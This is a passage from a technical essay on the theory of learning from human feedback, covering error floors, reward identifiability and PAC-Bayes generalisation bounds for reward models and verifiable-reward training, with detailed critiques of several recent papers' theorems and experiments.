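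If the loss in the example with ten features is the share of features that the assistant gets wrong, then R(D) = 10·(1 − h(D)) bits, where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability D. Setting this equal to 1 bit gives D = 0.316. With Δ = 1/10, the Fano bound for the same loss is only 0.08.

The rate–distortion figure is close to what one click can achieve. The assistant can ask whether the user wants more than half of the features, then include all of them or none. This gets 37.7% of the features wrong on average, compared with 45% if the assistant asks about one feature and guesses the rest.

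### The claim of a universal floor

Rodriguez Dominguez makes the much broader claim that if human signals do not fully reveal the correct answer, any model that learns only from them keeps a positive excess risk, even with unlimited data, computing power and model size. The paper argues for this in six frameworks, including information theory, PAC-Bayes and causal inference, and attributes the excess risk to noise, distorted preferences and the limits of language.

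The main theorem compares a model's true risk, measured against the correct answers, with its risk measured against the human signals. Let γ_H be the smallest excess true risk among the models that fit the human signals best. The theorem states that, as the data grow, the learner's excess true risk ends up at γ_H or more. This part is correct, because training on human signals leads to a model that fits them best. But the theorem assumes that this lower bound is positive (Assumption 3), and the PAC-Bayes version assumes a positive gap in the same way.

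The assumption can fail even when the signals are far from perfect. Suppose raters answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and their errors are random. Any single label may be wrong, but the correct rule still predicts the labels best, so γ_H is zero. A rule that is wrong on 5% of questions mispredicts 23% of the labels, while the correct rule mispredicts 20%. If the correct rule is on a list of a million, the finite-class bound guarantees that about 39,000 labels are enough to find, with 95% probability, a rule with a true error of at most 5%.

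This example also exposes a problem with the rate–distortion argument. One such label carries 0.28 bits about the correct answer, which corresponds to an error of 20% for a single yes-or-no answer. If the capacity in the theorem is that of one label, the learner's error should never fall below 20%, yet 39,000 labels bring it to 5%. This is possible because the model learns a shared rule from everyone's labels, so its answer to a new question can be more accurate than one rater's. If the capacity instead covers the whole dataset, the example doesn't contradict the theorem, but the capacity grows with n and the error floor can disappear.

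In Theorem 7, the utility that people reward is the true utility plus a bias. According to the theorem, the policy with the highest rewarded utility is strictly worse than the truly best policy whenever the bias varies between policies. This is false, and a counterexample needs only two policies.

| Policy | True utility | Bias | Rewarded utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

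The bias varies, but it favours A, the better policy, so optimising the rewarded utility still selects A and loses no true utility. The proof derives an inequality between two biases and then wrongly claims the reverse inequality "by symmetry". The two policies' roles are not symmetrical, since one maximises both utilities and the other need only maximise the true one. It does follow that the true utility lost is at most the bias in favour of the chosen policy minus the bias in favour of the best one. A bias of 1.2 in favour of B alone would lead the developer to select B and lose 1 unit of true utility.

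The paper's causal argument is sounder. If people would give the same labels, with the same probabilities, whichever of two answers is correct, then their labels contain no information about which one is. Suppose half of a set of programs have a security hole that raters cannot see. A learner that has only the raters' labels on these programs will misclassify half of them. It might do better if it has learned to recognise such holes from simpler programs where raters do notice them, but the labels cannot confirm that what it learned applies to the harder programs. Rodriguez Dominguez therefore proves only that the learner fails in some world compatible with the data.

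### Experiments on the proposed floor

Rodriguez Dominguez also ran three experiments that mix human signals with an auxiliary signal. In each, a model chooses between two answers, and a weight α sets how much the human-based score counts. The first used 1,000 training pairs and 300 test pairs from a public dataset of human preferences. The auxiliary signal was the probability that TinyLlama, a small language model, assigned to each answer. The other two used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, with one correct and one incorrect answer in each pair.

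| Test | Human-based score only | Mixed | Auxiliary signal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, BERT-tiny | 0.399 | 0.458 | not given |
| Preferences, DistilRoBERTa | 0.433 | 0.440 | not given |
| Preferences, RoBERTa-base | 0.441 | 0.465 | not given |
| GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| HumanEval | 0.481 | 0.481 | 1.000 |

(The mixed column gives the best mixture tried for preferences and equal weights for the other two.)

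All the preference accuracies are below 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing. Lack of information can reduce a model to guessing, but it cannot make the model reliably worse than chance. Reversing every choice of the first model would raise its accuracy from 0.399 to 0.601. Results like these suggest a sign error or a mismatch between the training and test data. The test also measures agreement with human choices, so it could not have detected cases where those choices were wrong.

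The results for larger datasets do not show an error floor either. With only human labels, the accuracy of RoBERTa-base rose from 0.349 with 2,000 training pairs to 0.457 with 16,000, and the other two models also improved. The paper reports that mixed supervision matched or beat human labels at every size, but with 8,000 pairs, human labels alone did better for all three models. In a synthetic test with a known reward, accuracy stayed between 0.493 and 0.513 at every α, close to guessing even when the human signal had no weight.

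On GSM8K, the auxiliary signal is 1 if an answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The same key determines which answer is correct, so the signal alone must score 1.000. The experiment shows that a developer who already has the right answers does not need raters. It does not vary the number of human labels, so it cannot show whether the 0.696 would persist with more.

The HumanEval experiment has the same design, with program tests in place of the key. The "human" signal is a reward model trained to judge style. An equal mixture of the two signals did no better than this model alone. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to the normalisation of the scores. The same result would follow if the normalisation gives the two answers in each pair scores of +1 and −1 and ties count as errors. Equally weighted signals would then cancel to a tie whenever they disagree, so the mixture would be correct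 only where the style model was already right.

### Noise, bias and ambiguity

More labels average out random errors when raters share a target, but not systematic ones. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one. A single rater picks the wrong answer 60% of the time, but the majority of 101 raters picks it about 98% of the time, so more labels increase the learner's confidence in the wrong answer.

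Even without bias, several rewards may fit unlimited data equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which ones for agents that take many steps. Suppose raters compare whole trajectories and follow the Bradley–Terry model, with later rewards discounted by a factor g per step. Their choices then determine the reward for every step the agent could take, except for what theorists call potential shaping. This adds

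g·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ is any function that has the same value in all starting situations.

For example, a reward function could give an agent a bonus for opening a search page and take it away on leaving. Over a whole trajectory these amounts cancel, up to a constant shared by all trajectories, so no comparison changes. The best policy stays the same too, so the ambiguity is harmless. If raters can also compare short fragments, including single steps and empty trajectories, their choices remove this ambiguity.

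A rater who never made mistakes would reveal less than one who sometimes does. Under Bradley–Terry, the share of votes shows how much better one outcome is than another, while perfectly consistent choices show only the order. Suppose a failed report is worth 0, a decent one 1 and an excellent one either 3 or 10. An infallible rater ranks the three in the same order in both cases. But an agent choosing between a guaranteed decent report and a 25% chance of an excellent one, with failure otherwise, needs to know how much an excellent report is worth. The gamble is worth 0.75 if an excellent report is worth 3 and 2.5 if it is worth 10, so it is the better choice only in the second case. Skalse and colleagues stress that the extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Xing's work on attention showed that raters whose attention varies between pairs do not provide this information.

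Some ambiguity in a learned reward causes errors only when the environment changes. Suppose an agent learns from demonstrations in which an action succeeds half the time. The action's average reward is 0 whether success earns +1 and failure −1, or the reverse, so the expert behaves the same under both rewards. If the success rate later rises to 90%, the average becomes 0.8 under the first reward and −0.8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that for data of this kind, the learned reward can imply any average value for every action whose consequences have changed. Comparisons of whole trajectories reduce this ambiguity because raters see whether the action succeeded, but they provide no information about outcomes that were impossible during training.

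These results assume that the learner knows how a person's preferences lead to their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. Without the assumption, even a learner that predicts the person's behaviour perfectly cannot tell what the person wants, because for any reward, some planner would produce the same behaviour. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

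A person who always picks the polite reply may want politeness and choose well, want rudeness and choose wrongly every time, or want neither and act from habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the person in more environments does not show which is true. Hedging does not help much either, because whatever policy the learner adopts, some reward compatible with the behaviour gives it a regret of at least half the largest possible.

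Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the reward and having the planner pursue the opposite of what it is given adds only a few symbols, so explanations that attribute exactly opposite wishes to a person are almost equally simple. An explanation that ignores rewards is among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is longer, because it has to include facts about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

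People can infer each other's wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" about sensible behaviour, which they could not have learned from observation alone. The Bradley–Terry model contains one such assumption, that people pick the better answer more often than the worse one. A model with the opposite assumption and every reward multiplied by −1 would fit any set of comparisons equally well. Developers can measure how often raters choose correctly on questions with known answers, but they still have to assume that raters are as accurate where nobody knows the answer.

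## PAC-Bayes bounds for models trained on feedback

The finite-class bound treats every setting of a model's weights equally, but in practice a reward model starts from a pre-trained model and usually ends up near it. PAC-Bayes bounds use this fact. Before seeing the labels, the developer fixes a prior P, a probability distribution over models. After training, the developer chooses a posterior Q, which can put most or all of its probability on the trained model. The guarantee then depends on KL(Q‖P), which measures how far the posterior is from the prior, instead of on the number of possible models.

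### The theorem and its proof

Let R(Q) be the average risk of models drawn from Q, and R̂(Q) their average empirical risk. Suppose that the n labels are independent draws from one source, that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that the developer chose P without looking at the labels. For n of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

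David McAllester published the first PAC-Bayes theorems in the late 1990s. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013) reduced the logarithmic term to the one shown here.

With 10,000 comparisons, a KL divergence of 500 nats and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 8.3, so the gap is at most √(508.3/20,000), or about 0.16. A reward model that mispredicts 27% of its training labels would mispredict at most 43% of new ones. With 100,000 comparisons and the same KL, the bound on the gap falls to about 0.05. For scale, 500 nats is 721 bits, or about 90 characters of plain text at 8 bits per character.

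The proof measures the distance between empirical and true risk with kl(p‖q), the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that does so with probability q. For any single model f fixed in advance, Maurer shows that e^(n·kl(R̂(f)‖R(f))) has an expected value of at most 2√n over the random draw of labels. Now average this quantity over the prior:

W = E_P[e^(n·kl(R̂(f)‖R(f)))].

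Because P does not depend on the labels, the expected value of W is also at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ, so W is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

The next step is the change-of-measure inequality, which also gave the limit on how far reward errors can shift during training. For any function g and any Q, it states that

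E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^g].

With g = n·kl(R̂(f)‖R(f)), the last term is ln W, so the average of kl(R̂(f)‖R(f)) over Q is at most (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n. Since kl is convex, the same bound holds for kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)). Pinsker's inequality, 2(R − R̂)² ≤ kl(R̂‖R), then gives the square-root bound in the theorem.

Change of measure replaces the union bound used for a finite list. As Seldin explains, it relates every possible Q to the single prior without using probability, and randomness enters only through W. The argument therefore works for infinitely many models, and it lets the developer search for Q by any method, including minimising the bound itself. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*. Their algorithm recomputes a PAC-Bayes bound at intervals while training a control policy and uses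 the result to guide exploration.

Leaving out Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter bound when the training error is small. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, a training error of 2% gives a bound of 18% with the inequality and 10% without it. At a training error of 27%, the bounds are 42.9% and 42.4%, so leaving it out helps little when human labels are noisy.

The independence assumption is easy to violate. Counting ten comparisons from each of 1,000 conversations as 10,000 independent labels makes the bound look tighter than it is, because comparisons from the same conversation are related. The steps of an agent's trajectory are also dependent, since each situation follows from the last. Zitouni and colleagues account for this with a bound that depends on the mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting point hardly affects where the agent is.

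### Vacuous bounds and the choice of prior

A bound on risk is vacuous if it is no tighter than what we already knew. With a uniform prior over the 2^65,536 rules in the earlier LLaMA example, 10,000 comparisons give a gap of 1.5, which is vacuous because risk can't exceed 1. For comparisons, a useful bound must be below 0.5, the risk of guessing at random. A reward model with a training error of 27% on 10,000 comparisons has a bound below 0.5 only if its KL is below about 1,050 nats.

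The theorem holds for any prior fixed in advance. A bad choice makes the bound loose but not false. A pre-trained model is a natural centre for the prior. Let P add independent normal noise with standard deviation s to each pre-trained weight, and let Q add the same noise to each fine-tuned weight. If w₀ and w are the two sets of weights, then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2s²).

The bound penalises only the distance that fine-tuning moved the weights. A prior centred on zero would also penalise what the model learned in pre-training. A KL of 500 corresponds to a distance of about 32s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise added to each weight. Increasing s lowers the KL, but R̂(Q) is the average error of the noisy models, so predictions have to remain accurate under the larger noise.

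The pre-training text must not include the labels. If a public preference dataset was part of the corpus, the prior depends on the data and the theorem no longer applies.

Developers can also build a prior from some of the labels. They might train a first model on 5,000 of the 10,000 comparisons, centre the prior on it, continue training on all 10,000, and calculate the bound from the 5,000 that the first model didn't use. If this lowers the KL from 500 to 50, the gap falls from 0.16 to 0.076. Halving the KL to 250 would not reduce the gap, because the bound is calculated from half as many labels.

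A developer who trains on only the first 5,000 labels can test the model on the rest. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the gap to 0.017 with 95% confidence, which is much tighter than either PAC-Bayes figure. When labels are plentiful, a test set usually gives the tighter bound. PAC-Bayes is more useful when labels are too scarce to set aside, or when the aim is to explain why training generalises at all.

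Both methods certify only that a reward model predicts new labels from the same source, not that it has recovered the target or will stay accurate once the policy changes. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) accounts for a change in policy by multiplying the reward error by a coverage coefficient.

### Compressing a fine-tuning update

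A continuous prior over real-valued weights gives any single model zero probability, so KL(Q‖P) is infinite when Q puts all its probability on the trained model. Adding noise to the weights solves this, as does compressing the model into one of a countable set of short messages.

Suppose the developer fixes a code in advance, and the change from the pre-trained to the fine-tuned weights takes C bits to write down in it. A prior can give each such update a probability of roughly 2^(−C). With all of Q's weight on the trained model,

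KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(update)) ≤ C·ln 2 + 2·ln C.

The second term accounts for telling the decoder how long the message is. An update of about 700 bits thus has a KL divergence of 500 nats. The pre-trained weights add nothing to the message, because the decoder already has them. Developers can shorten the message by training fewer parameters and by rounding each one to one of a few permitted values.

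Lotfi and colleagues (2023) used this approach to obtain non-vacuous bounds for the pre-training of language models, where a given model's loss on a given text is a fixed number. A chatbot's score on a prompt, however, depends on which answer it samples. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extended the method to this case.

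### Bounds for models trained on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program takes the place of the reward model. It compares a mathematical answer with the key, for example, or runs a program's unit tests. Zhu, Alur and Kang worked with Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, in three stages:

1. They trained a "teacher" for each domain with LoRA, a method that freezes the pre-trained weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix.
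2. They trained a much more constrained "student" to match the teacher's probabilities, token by token, on answers that the student itself had written. The student used TinyLoRA, which builds each addition from fixed random matrices and just 16 trainable numbers. With 249 matrices to adapt, that makes 3,984 numbers.
3. They rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result.

The bound penalises only the length of the student's final description, however much the teacher learned, because the theorem places no restrictions on how the developer finds the model. Standard LoRA applied directly to the same 4-billion-parameter model gave only vacuous bounds, however coarsely its weights were rounded. Training the TinyLoRA student by reinforcement learning without a teacher lowered the bound by 15% on average.

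The proof handles random answers using Gumbel noise, which also underlies the Bradley–Terry model. Adding independent Gumbel noise to the temperature-scaled score of every possible next token and picking the token with the highest total is equivalent to sampling from the model. Once the noise is drawn, the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the update. The proof can then apply Hoeffding's inequality first to the prompts and then to the noise, each time with a weighted union bound that gives each update a share of the permitted failure probability in proportion to its prior.

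With n prompts and g sampled answers per prompt, the true accuracy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least the measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√g)·√((C·ln 2 + 2·ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

Zhu, Alur and Kang sampled 64 answers to each of 4,096 randomly chosen prompts, because testing every prompt would have taken a lot of compute. Sampling adds about 2.2 percentage points to the gap. Their figures for the prompts and the updates give the following gaps at δ = 0.05.

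| Domain | Prompts | Update (bits) | Largest gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries (SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

Every update fits in less than a kilobyte. The programming and general-knowledge updates are the shortest because over 80% of their numbers take the same value, close to zero. The students kept between 84% and 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

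In all four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the original model's measured accuracy. For database queries, an appendix also bounds the raw training reward, which runs from −1 to 1. The reported guarantee is 0.56, compared with measured rewards of 0.64 for the student and 0.04 for the original model. By the formula above, a range of 2 doubles the gap to about 0.12, so the guarantee should be nearer 0.52, which would still be far above the original model's reward.

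These are real guarantees for a model of useful size, but they are tight mostly because the theorem counts prompts that training never used. Each training stage ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so the two stages together used at most 25,600 prompts. The theorem can validly count the whole dataset, but if it counted only those 25,600, the gap for mathematics would be about 39 points instead of 10.9. At least 94% of the prompts in each domain were left over, so an ordinary test on 4,096 of them would have certified the accuracy to within about 2 points.

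Human feedback datasets are rarely that large. Suppose a developer could compress a reward model's update to 3,426 bits, the size of the programming student's. With 10,000 comparisons, the gap would be 35 points, which would make the bound vacuous for a model with a training error of 27%. Reducing the gap to 5 points would take about 480,000 comparisons. To obtain a useful bound from 10,000 human labels, the developer would have to find a far shorter update that still predicts the labels well.

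The guarantee covers average accuracy on new prompts from the same dataset, as measured by the checking program, so a faulty program that passes weak unit tests counts as correct. For a different domain, Zhu, Alur and Kang use labelled prompts from that domain and a plain Hoeffding bound, which doesn't depend on the length of the update. The student trained on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's, while the student trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy on mathematics 4 points below the original model's. They note that nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

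### A bound for a variational reward model

*VRM* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) applies PAC-Bayes directly to a reward model. The model first infers from the prompt how much weight to give to objectives such as honesty and helpfulness. It then infers a set of features for each answer and calculates the reward from the weights and features. Both inferences produce probability distributions instead of single values. Training keeps these distributions close to fixed priors, which suggests a comparison with PAC-Bayes.

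For N comparisons, their theorem states that the risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most

√((D + ln(1/δ) + 2.5·ln N + 8) / (2N − 1)),

where D is the sum, over all N training comparisons, of the KL divergences between the inferred distributions and their priors. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe the gap as a small penalty when the sample is large. But D grows with N. If the average divergence is 0.5 nats per comparison, the gap never falls below 0.5, however many labels there are.

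The formula can never guarantee a risk below 50%. If every divergence were zero, the features of both answers would come from the same distribution and the model could only guess. By Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of D/N can bring the training error at most √(D/(2N)) below 50%. The formula then adds slightly more than that amount to the training error.

The proof calculates the divergence for a single comparison and sums over the training set only in its last line. Using the single-comparison value throughout would make the gap shrink with N, but the resulting bound would be false. Suppose 10,000 labels are coin flips, and a network memorises them by giving each winning answer a feature with mean 2 and each losing answer one with mean −2, both with standard deviation 1. If the prior is a standard normal distribution, the divergence is 4 nats and the training error is 0.2%. The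 formula would then bound the risk at about 5%, although the true risk is 50%. The bound fails because the divergence includes the inferred distributions but omits the weights of the network that produces them, which were also fitted to the labels.

Liu, Xu and colleagues claim that their bound is tighter than one for an ordinary reward model, whose KL divergence they describe as fixed. They calculate neither bound, and an ordinary reward model's KL divergence is not fixed, since it depends on how far training moves the weights.

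The measured results do favour their design. Their model was 92.4% accurate on a cleaned subset of UltraFeedback, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model, and 85.4% accurate on the safety part of RewardBench, compared with 76.7%. The theorem does not explain these gains. GPT-4 supplied the training labels, so even a valid bound would have certified only how well the model predicts GPT-4's preferences.

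### Process reward models trained on formal proofs

Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning instead of just the final answer. An earlier project called FOVER trained such models on labels from Z3, a program that checks logical constraints, and Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The resulting models also became better at spotting errors in ordinary mathematics and in natural-language reasoning. Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain this transfer with a PAC-Bayes theorem. For n labelled steps, the theorem limits the average risk on the test tasks to the average training error plus

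Δ + D + 2DL + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√n/δ)) / (2n)) + 2·Rad_n.

Δ is the probability that the checking program gives a wrong label. D is the total variation distance between the distributions of training and test steps, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of steps. L measures how sharply the model's scores can change from one step to another, and Rad_n is the Rademacher complexity of the class of models. More labels do not reduce the terms containing Δ and D. The theorem also assumes that the labelled steps are independent, although steps from the same proof are not.

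Rahman and Alsharari report bound values but do not specify the prior or posterior, or give values for KL(Q‖P), L or Rad_n. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model by ordinary gradient descent, which produces a single set of weights. Without added noise or compression, a posterior concentrated on those weights has infinite KL from any smooth prior. The Rademacher term is also an obstacle because 2·Rad_n is already 1 for a network that can fit any pattern of labels.

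The reported values are also inconsistent with the theorem. At D = 0.30, the paper gives a bound of 0.252, but the theorem adds D in full to nonnegative terms, so the bound must be at least 0.30. In another table, removing the terms with D widens the gap between the bound and the measured error from 2.3 points to 3.7. Removing a positive term from an upper bound lowers it, so the gap should have narrowed.

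The measured error differs between Rahman and Alsharari's tables. A verification accuracy of 78.6% implies an error of 21.4%, but elsewhere the paper lists an error of 8.2% beside the same accuracy. They describe the bound as 1.9 times the measured error on average, but their main table implies a ratio of 1.1. These figures do not support the claim that the bounds are tight.

The theorem would do little to explain the transfer even with correct numbers. Steps in a formal proof look very different from steps in an argument about everyday language, so a classifier could easily tell them apart. The total variation distance is then close to 1, so the bound is vacuous on the tasks where FOVER's improvement was surprising.

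## Putting feedback capacity into a PAC-Bayes bound

A developer can compute KL(Q‖P) only after training, because it depends on the trained model. *The Alignment Bottleneck* tries to bound it in advance using C, the capacity of human feedback. The reasoning is that a limit on what raters can convey also limits what a model can learn from them. Since C also appears in the paper's error floor, it would then bound the risk from above and below. The paper is a single-author preprint by Wenjun Cao and has no experiments. Nobody appears to have published a reply to it.

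### KL divergence as information about the data

Let D be the training data, meaning n prompts with their labels, and let θ be the trained weights, drawn from Q. Different data would have led to a different Q. Averaged over possible datasets,

E_D[KL(Q‖P)] = I(D; θ) + KL(Q̄‖P).

Q̄ is the average posterior, the distribution of θ for someone who knows the training procedure but not the data. The first term on the right is the information the weights contain about the data. The second is the amount added when the prior P differs from Q̄. The result follows from splitting ln(Q/P) into ln(Q/Q̄) + ln(Q̄/P) and averaging each part.

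Suppose the data are a single fair coin flip, and the learner picks rule A after heads and rule B after tails. If the prior gives each rule 50%, the KL divergence is 0.69 nats either way, all of which is information about the flip. If the prior gives A 90%, the divergence is 0.11 nats after heads and 2.30 after tails, or 1.20 on average. The extra 0.51 nats come from the mismatch between the prior and how often the learner picks each rule.

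With P = Q̄ the mismatch vanishes and, as *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) points out, the KL divergence becomes mutual information. A developer can rarely compute Q̄, since that would take training on many fresh datasets. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, avoid the prior altogether. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that

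average generalisation gap ≤ √(I(D; θ)/(2n)),

where the average is over datasets and any randomness in training.

The proof uses the same σ√(2·KL) inequality that limited how far reward errors can shift during policy training. Here it compares models paired with their own training data to models paired with independent data, and the KL divergence between the two is I(D; θ) by definition. An average of n losses has σ of at most 1/(2√n), which gives the formula.

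Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a similar bound for analysts who calculate many statistics and choose which one to report. The reported value is biased by at most σ√(2I), where I is the information that the choice carries about the calculated values. For example, suppose a developer scores 100 checkpoints on 1,000 held-out labels and keeps the best. The choice carries at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, so the chosen checkpoint's measured accuracy is at most 4.8 percentage points too high on average.

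When applied to training, the bound of Russo and Zou depends only on the information θ contains about the empirical risks of the candidate models. It is never larger than the bound of Xu and Raginsky, which depends on all the information θ contains about the data. The gap can be large. For example, if training goes through the labels in a fixed order, the final weights might contain information about that order. The order of 10,000 labels has an entropy of about 82,000 nats but doesn't affect any empirical risk. Xu and Raginsky use the larger quantity because it is easier to evaluate.

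Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, instead measure how much information the weights contain about each training example separately. This ignores information that exists only in combinations of examples, such as whether raters picked the first answer an even number of times.

### Adding the capacity

In the model of *The Alignment Bottleneck*, every item has its own target. Write Uⁿ for the list of all n targets. Since training uses only the data, the chain rule gives

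I(D; θ) = I(Uⁿ; θ) + I(D; θ | Uⁿ).

The first part is the information the weights contain about what people wanted. The second is the information they contain about the data once every target is known. The paper calls the second part residual information and assumes it is at most some number ρ.

By the data-processing inequality, the weights cannot reveal more about the targets than the data do. Each item contributes at most C through the feedback, plus I(U; S) through the prompt. (A prompt in French, for instance, suggests that the user wants an answer in French.) Together,

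E_D[KL(Q‖P)] ≤ nC + nI(U; S) + ρ + KL(Q̄‖P).

The generalisation bound divides this by 2n and takes the square root, so the capacity part becomes √(C/2) for every n, with C in nats. The table sets the other terms to zero and compares this part with the floor for 1,024 equally likely targets under 0–1 loss. The last column uses a conversion explained below.

| C (bits) | Error floor | Capacity part of the gap, on average | Capacity part, with 95% confidence |
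|---|---|---|---|
| 0.159 (a rater who is right 73% of the time) | 0.88 | 0.23 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 3.72 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.18 | 5.27 |

Even the average bound is vacuous once C + I(U; S) reaches 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits.

More capacity reduces the lower bound but loosens the upper bound. The upper bound loosens because a larger C means the weights could hold more about the data, not because better raters make models generalise worse. The weights would hold nC only if they retained everything that every person conveyed. An assistant that asks each new user one question, and has learned to act on the reply, doesn't need to remember anything about earlier users. Its actual I(Uⁿ; θ) could be close to zero, but the bound still uses nC.

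The result is no better for a reward model that predicts comparisons. With raters who are right 73% of the time, even a model with the true rewards mispredicts 27% of labels, and adding √(C/2) ≈ 0.23 gives a bound just over 50%, which is no better than guessing. The bound is at least 50% at any rater accuracy p, because √(C/2) is at least p − 0.5 by Pinsker's inequality. The bound has to hold even when the better answer in each pair is an independent coin flip, in which case nobody could predict new labels better than chance.

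### From an average to one dataset

The limit on KL(Q‖P) holds only on average over datasets, but a developer has just one. The divergence could be small for most datasets and very large for a few. *The Alignment Bottleneck* uses Markov's inequality to show that, with probability at least 1 − η, the KL divergence is at most 1/η times its average. For η = 0.05, this multiplies the limit by 20 and the square root by about 4.5, which gives the last column of the table.

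The capacity part falls below 0.5 with this confidence only if C is under 0.036 bits, which corresponds to a rater who is right about 61% of the time. Setting η to 0.5 loosens the bound by a factor of only 1.4, but then the guarantee may fail for half of all datasets.

Other information bounds have the same problem. In Xu and Raginsky's theorem, the number of labels needed for a given failure probability includes a term proportional to the mutual information divided by that probability. A developer who has already trained the model can compute KL(Q‖P) directly, as in the bounds for compressed updates. The developer then doesn't need Markov's inequality or C.

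The paper's PAC-Bayes theorem also has ln(1/δ) where Maurer's standard version has ln(2√n/δ). The paper presents this as a known result without proof, and Maurer's argument does not give it. With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the term is 3.0 instead of 8.3, which changes the gap by less than 0.001 when the KL divergence is 500. The final formula also adds ln(1/δ)/(2n), or 0.00015, outside the square root. A separate term should have its own square root, which would make it 0.012. Both errors are small compared with the capacity part, which is at least 0.23.

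### When both bounds concern the same risk

The floor is a lower limit on the loss measured against the target, while the PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on a loss that the developer can calculate from prompts and labels. *The Alignment Bottleneck* combines them under two conditions. The training data must come from the same mixture of equally likely targets as the floor, and the developer must use what the paper calls the canonical loss, which is the average true loss of an answer given the prompt and the feedback.

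Suppose 90% of the users who click "brief" want a brief answer. After that click, a brief answer has a canonical loss of 0.1 and a detailed one has a canonical loss of 0.9. The canonical loss averaged over all prompts and clicks equals the true risk.

But to calculate it, the developer needs to know the probability of the target given the feedback, here 90%, and labels alone do not provide this. A developer who knew this probability for every prompt and click would have nothing left to learn, because the best answer would be the one with the lowest canonical loss.

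The paper also allows an ordinary loss, provided that the average true loss is at most α times the observable loss plus β. For example, suppose each label matches the target with probability 0.8, and the observable loss is 1 when an answer disagrees with its label. An answer that agrees with its label is wrong 20% of the time, and one that disagrees is wrong 80% of the time, so β is 0.2 and α is the difference, 0.6. Even if a model reproduces every label, the bound guarantees only that its true risk is at most 0.2. The developer needs questions with known answers to find α and β.

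### One target for all the labels

In RLHF, the labels mostly concern wishes that people share. If a single target U lies behind all of them, the same steps give

I(D; θ) = I(U; θ) + I(D; θ | U),

and the first part can never exceed the entropy of U. For 1,024 possible targets that is 6.9 nats, whether there are a hundred labels or a million. With 10,000 labels, the target contributes 0.019 to the gap, compared with 0.59 when every item has its own target and C is 1 bit. The contribution now shrinks as 1/√n. Capacity limits the target part only for the first few labels, until nC exceeds the entropy.

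A target made of d real-valued weights can have infinite entropy, but n labels reveal only a finite part of it. They typically determine each weight to within an error of order 1/√n. That is enough to distinguish about √n values per weight, or ½·ln n nats. The target part therefore grows like (d/2)·ln n. For d = 4,096, it contributes 0.97 to the gap at 10,000 labels and 0.12 at a million.

Xu and Raginsky get the same growth by rounding the weights to a grid whose spacing shrinks as 1/√n. If the weight vector has length at most B, the rounded weights contain at most d·ln(2B√(dn)) nats of information, including any residual information. With B = 1 and a million labels, the gap is then at most 0.16. Without rounding or some other restriction, ρ has no such limit, and when labels are plentiful, whether the bound is useful depends on ρ.

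### What the residual contains

When the target is known, the weights can still reveal which prompts and answers the data contained, and the label noise, which is how raters' labels departed from what the target predicts. A label from a rater who is right 73% of the time has 0.16 bits of signal and 0.84 bits of noise. If the weights memorise the noise in all n labels, ρ is 0.58n nats and contributes 0.54 to the gap, however large n is.

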